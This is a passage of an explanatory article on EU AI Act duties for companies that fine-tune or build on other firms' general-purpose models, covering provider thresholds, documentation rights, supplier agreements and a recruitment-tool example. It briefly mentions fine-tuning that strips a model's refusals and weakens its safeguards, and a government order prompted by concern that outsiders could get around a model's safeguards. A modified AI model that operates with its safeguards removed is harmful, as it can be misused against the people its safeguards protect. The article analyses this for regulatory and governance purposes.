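In principle, the Commission can deal with both cases, because the compute threshold is only an indication and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. But DLA Piper reasonably finds that phrase too vague. A company whose fine-tuning uses little compute but changes the model drastically cannot tell from the guidelines whether it has become a provider.

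It is also unclear who is responsible for changes below the threshold. The European Commission holds those who make large modifications to systemic-risk models responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A lab that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can do this fairly well, because it can inspect the data and test the result, but a developer that has published its weights cannot see what people do with them.

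The gap is serious for open-weight models with systemic risk, because a modifier who became a provider would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It matters less for ordinary GPAI models, where the modifier would only have to document the change, respect copyright and publish a summary of the new training data. Those duties would not make a dangerous modification safe, so a stricter test would achieve little there.

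*The regulation of fine-tuning*, a journal article in the University of Oxford's research archive, proposes an alternative. Its hybrid legal test would separate substantial from insubstantial modifications by combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases risk. This test could classify the model that had lost its refusals as substantially modified. The law firm Freshfields has suggested other possible criteria, such as the technical and organisational effort involved, or whether the model still matches the specifications in its documentation. An advantage of the second is that a downstream company could check it without knowing how the lab trained the model.

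The case for a compute threshold is that thousands of companies fine-tune models and few have a safety team. Before training, they can calculate the compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. To assess the change in risk, they would have to test the model before and after every round of training, and experts might still disagree about the results. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson makes a similar argument for the 10^23 test of what counts as a GPAI model, calling it fairly straightforward and easy for companies to apply. The argument is weaker for the one-third test, which depends on a figure that another company may keep secret.

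The compute threshold works well for its main purpose, which is to let most companies establish quickly that they are not model providers. It is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous, and a company that deliberately weakens a model's safeguards should not be reassured by a low compute figure. The guidelines also do not apply to EU liability law, so staying below the threshold is no defence if the modified model causes harm.

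The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third threshold, but expects that more could as companies use more compute to modify models. It may revise its approach. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* (2026) predicts disputes and litigation over who counts as a model provider. Because the guidelines do not bind the courts, a court could rule that a company above the threshold is not a provider, or that a company below it is.

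## What should a company check when it builds on another company's model?

Most companies that use AI stay far below the one-third threshold, because they take a lab's model as it is and write software around it. In issue 34, Patel argues that this is now the main way large companies develop AI. He calls it "AI engineering", a term he takes from the engineer and author Chip Huyen.

Many companies have one procedure for AI they build and another for AI they buy. Patel calls that distinction outdated. The drug company's assistant, for example, is partly built and partly bought, because the company's engineers wrote the software but the lab trained the model that produces the answers. Older governance frameworks also tend to be designed for systems with a set purpose, such as forecasting sales, whereas a frontier model can do many things that nobody at the company planned for. Patel concludes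 that following mainstream frameworks, standards and regulations will not identify every risk, so companies have to do much of that work themselves.

Research on AI supply chains partly supports this. The Act assigns duties to a few defined roles, but Schnurr (2026) writes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that real supply chains are often far more complex. An AI agent that gives financial advice might coordinate separate agents for data analysis, trading and risk, each running on its own model, and query a search engine. The search engine's operator may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Still, the EU wrote the GPAI chapter for the kind of model Patel has in mind, so his complaint applies better to older standards than to the Act.

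Patel names five difficulties. Companies have to check that model providers comply with the Act, keep track of countries that restrict access to models, reconcile conflicting terms of use, work with models whose inner workings they cannot see, and deal with their suppliers' legal and reputational problems.

### What the provider must hand over

Patel advises companies to obtain the provider's documentation before building anything, and the law supports this. Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act gives companies that "intend to integrate" a model into an AI system a right to this information, so they can ask for it before they commit themselves. A company that only uses a finished product has no such right and depends on what the vendor tells it.

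The Act's minimum list, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, includes the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools and instructions needed for integration. It also includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Patel calls this information "technical documentation", the term used in the annex's heading, so a company should cite Annex XII in its request to avoid confusion with the authorities' file.

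For signatories of the Code of Practice, the *Model Documentation Form* divides the information between customers and authorities as follows.

| Subject | What a downstream company gets | What only authorities can get |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters | The exact number |
| Design | The general architecture and any earlier model it derives from | The main design choices and the reasons for them |
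| Training data | Types, broad sources and cleaning methods | Languages and regions covered, amount, and how the provider selected the data |
| Bias and unsuitable data | Nothing | Any methods the provider used to detect them |
| Resources | Hardware and software needed to run the model | Compute and energy used in training |

Annex XII requires the number of parameters, but the form gives downstream companies only a range. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the GPAI rules, finds significant omissions and misstatements in the Code as a whole, some of which could put providers that rely on it at legal risk. Customers should therefore not take a completed form as proof that they have received everything the Act entitles them to.

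Earlier drafts offered customers even less information. The German appliedAI Institute objected in its *Code of Practice Position Paper* that downstream companies would not learn a model's architecture, how the provider managed its data, or how much energy the model used. The final form gives them the architecture and the data-cleaning methods, but still not the energy figure.

Neither the annex nor the form's downstream column mentions test results, error rates or known failures. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), a law journal article, is therefore too optimistic in concluding that the Act ensures companies receive the information they need. The article makes the omission easy to miss by comparing the package to a "model card", a standard summary of a model's benchmark scores and known risks. Customers can still use Article 53 to argue for more, because it says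 the documentation must also give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories publish contact details and answer customers' requests for additional information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The customer must need the information to understand the model or to comply with the AI Act, and the provider can still protect its trade secrets. Signatories also update a model's documentation when the model changes and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years.

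A company that builds on an exempt open-source model can rely only on what the developer chose to publish, and it has to read the licence closely. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that licences for open-weight models are increasingly customised and may impose obligations well beyond crediting the developer. The licences of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application built on that model can also conflict. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited this chain in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* and warn that hidden conflicts expose companies to litigation. But a company that holds the weights can inspect the model more closely and keep running the same version for as long as the licence allows.

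### Does the law require a company to check its provider?

Article 53 puts its duties on the model provider and does not require customers to audit that provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) likewise found no specific obligations in the Act for companies that use someone else's GPAI model. Patel's advice to verify compliance is therefore a matter of prudence. He calls verification "important" but does not claim that the law requires it.

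High-risk systems are a partial exception, because Article 25(4) requires the company to have a written agreement with its model supplier. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the agreement is meant to let the company, as the system's provider, meet its own duties. The company would therefore have to ask how accurate the model is, but would not have to check whether the supplier has a copyright policy.

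This rule exempts open-source suppliers, except those that supply GPAI models. An open-source model developer may therefore need a written agreement with each customer that builds a high-risk system, even if it doesn't have to give customers Annex XII documentation. It is hard to see how this will work when anyone can download the weights without contacting the developer.

A company that turns a lab's finished chatbot into a high-risk system can expect more help. The amended Article 25(2) requires the chatbot's provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

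### Access, terms, opacity and reputation

Patel's examples of access restrictions are Chinese rules on which models may be used in public-facing applications and the EU's sanctions against Russia. In a later case, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, without a notice period.

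Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July through the platforms it controls, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A customer that used the model through another company's cloud could not assume that its own access had returned that day. A questionnaire about Anthropic's compliance would not have helped a customer predict the order, which concerned the possibility that outsiders could get around the model's safeguards.

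Terms of use conflict because they come in layers. A cloud platform has its own terms and also passes on those of each lab whose models it offers. Two models on the same platform may therefore have different rules on what customers can build or what happens to their data. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5. An engineer could have broken their company's promise to delete personal data immediately just by switching an application to that model.

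Patel considers meaningful explainability "virtually impossible" with a proprietary model, because the customer usually has no access to the weights and knows little about the training data. Teichmann agrees that a customer who uses a model through an interface cannot explain its inner workings, but suggests that the provider can. However, as Patel notes, even the experts who build these models struggle to explain their outputs, so better documentation would reduce the problem without solving it.

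Patel calls the last difficulty "contagion", meaning that the more a company builds on a lab's models, the more it suffers when the lab gets into trouble. Before the June order, the US Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A customer with its own Pentagon contracts would have needed to find out whether the label affected those contracts, even if it had no complaint about the model.

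### From paperwork to continuing oversight

Companies usually manage suppliers through questionnaires, contract clauses and procurement policies. Patel considers these necessary but not enough. A questionnaire records what a vendor was doing when it filled in the answers, but the vendor may change the product every few weeks. He worries that complete paperwork can look like good governance without reducing the most serious risks.

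Contracts protect customers less when a product depends on another company's model, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* (2026). Customers are used to one main contractor who answers for the whole product, but with AI, that contractor often depends on a model it does not control and cannot fix.

Patel's main remedy is a catalogue of the models the company has approved. It records the countries where staff may use each model, the terms that apply, the systems that run on it and how much compute the engineers use. With this catalogue, the company could have identified on the evening of 12 June which applications would stop working if a model became unavailable. A signed contract held by the legal department does not contain that information.

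He pairs the catalogue with training for engineers and data scientists, who choose the models but rarely read the contracts. They need to know, for instance, that switching models can change the rules on data, and that heavy fine-tuning can make the company a model provider.

Vendors' answers to questionnaires are also unverified assurances. Patel recommends trying a product in a closed environment before signing a large contract. He also recommends testing models on the company's own tasks and data, which he considers much more informative than public benchmarks. A model that scores well on those benchmarks may still misread the abbreviations in a drug company's trial reports.

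Patel wants companies themselves to monitor accuracy, user complaints and incidents after launch, and to reassess a product when the vendor adds a significant AI feature. The contract should ideally guarantee measurable performance and set out what happens if it drops. If the company cannot remove a limitation such as opacity, it should add its own safeguards and document them.

*Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, accepts that these checks are partly ordinary supplier management. But it points out that traditional reviews assume the buyer decides when to install a new release and can reproduce a failure on its own machines. A customer of a hosted model often can do neither, and after an incident each company holds only part of the records. The post recommends that a company make sure it can reconstruct events from records it can access before it relies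 on such a model for anything important. This is a useful addition to Patel's list, which covers monitoring but has little on logs.

### Example: a recruitment tool

Suppose the drug company plans to use a frontier model, through a cloud platform, to build a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the company will have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. It will also have the duties of a deployer, because its own recruiters will use the tool.

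The company starts with the acceptable use policy and the lab's description of unsuitable systems. If either rules out hiring decisions, the company needs another model. It then requests the Annex XII information, which shows what inputs the model accepts and broadly where its training data came from. The company most wants to know which languages and regions the data covered and what the lab did about bias, but those details are in the part of the form reserved for authorities. If the lab has signed the Code, the company can request them as additional information, explaining that it needs them to comply with the high-risk rules.

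The cloud platform complicates this. As Schnurr points out, a cloud customer has a contract with the platform and may have none with the lab. The company should therefore ask the platform in writing who will supply the information required by Article 25(4), and settle this before development begins. Its draft agreement could cover:

- known weaknesses in comparing or ranking people
- access for testing before and after launch
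- advance notice of changes to the model and of its retirement
- prompt warning of serious incidents
- how long the lab and the platform keep applicants' data.

In the catalogue, the company records the model's exact version, the region where it runs, both sets of terms, the documentation date, the compute used for any fine-tuning, and a possible substitute.

To test the tool, the company could run it on past applications that it may lawfully reuse and compare the tool's recommendations with those of experienced recruiters who have not seen the tool's output. It could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's, or in German and in Polish, and see whether the recommendation changes. It should also repeat the run with the CVs in a different order, since the order should not affect a candidate's chances. The company should set its pass marks before it sees the results.

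The tool will also give reasons for each recommendation, but a plausible reason does not prove that the model used it. As a safeguard, recruiters could read every application in full and record their own reasons, and the tool would never reject anyone automatically. Teichmann notes that deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. If each log entry includes the model version, the company can later find out which version assessed an applicant.

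When the lab releases an update, the company should stay on the old version if the platform allows it, and switch only after the new one passes the same tests. It should also get the revised documentation and check whether the terms have changed. If the platform updates the model automatically, the company should pause the tool until it has repeated the tests.

If an American export order or a withdrawal ordered by the AI Office suddenly makes the model unavailable, the company can follow the advice in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm tells customers to find every direct and indirect connection to the model, including fallback settings that might still send data to it. They should disable or redirect those connections, and record when access stopped and which model replaced it. The firm also warns that the substitute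 may need its own compliance review. The recruiters would read applications without the tool until the substitute has passed the tests. The company should then reassess everyone who applied for the same job, so that the same model judges all competing candidates.

### How practical is the advice?

Patel writes for large companies, and a firm with 40 employees cannot do all of this. Some of the work is easy to scale down. A firm that uses one model for two purposes can keep its catalogue in a short spreadsheet, and restricting staff to a single approved model removes most conflicts between terms. Testing and monitoring are harder to reduce, because a recruitment tool can treat applicants just as unfairly in a small firm as in a large one. The Act's recitals call for simpler compliance for small model providers, but this doesn't help small customers.

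Small customers also have little bargaining power. Patel advises companies to influence a vendor's plans and secure guaranteed performance levels. This is realistic for a pharmaceutical group with a large contract, but much less so for a firm that accepts standard terms online. Such a firm can still use rights that do not depend on its size, such as the Annex XII package and the Code's 14-day rule. If it provides an AI system built on the model, it can also use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

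For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) gives even a small firm a legal basis for demanding an agreement. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms, which would spare small firms from drafting their own. But Schnurr warns that suppliers who find these duties uncertain or excessive may stop serving high-risk customers, who would then have to find another model.

Teichmann argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A recruiter knows the jobs and the applicants, so it is better placed than the lab to notice that a tool underrates applicants who have taken career breaks. The lab controls the training data and can change the model. On this view, Patel is right to insist on local testing, but a customer's tests cannot do the lab's share of the work or fully replace the information the lab does not provide.

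The number of applications also limits what a company can detect. If the tool recommends about 30% of applicants, a common rule of thumb says that an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* between two groups' recommendation rates requires roughly 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *d*² applications from each group. That is about 1,300 per group for a gap of five percentage points and about 8,400 for a gap of two. The drug company may have that many, but the small firm will not. Testing with altered copies of the same CV takes fewer applications, because everything else about the candidate stays the same, but it only reveals biases that someone thought to test for.

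Tests also cannot show whether the lab obtained its training data lawfully, or rule out rare failures that the test cases never trigger. A company can reasonably accept those gaps in a tool that summarises meetings, but if the tool affects who gets a job, a lab's refusal to explain what it did about bias is a good reason to choose another model.
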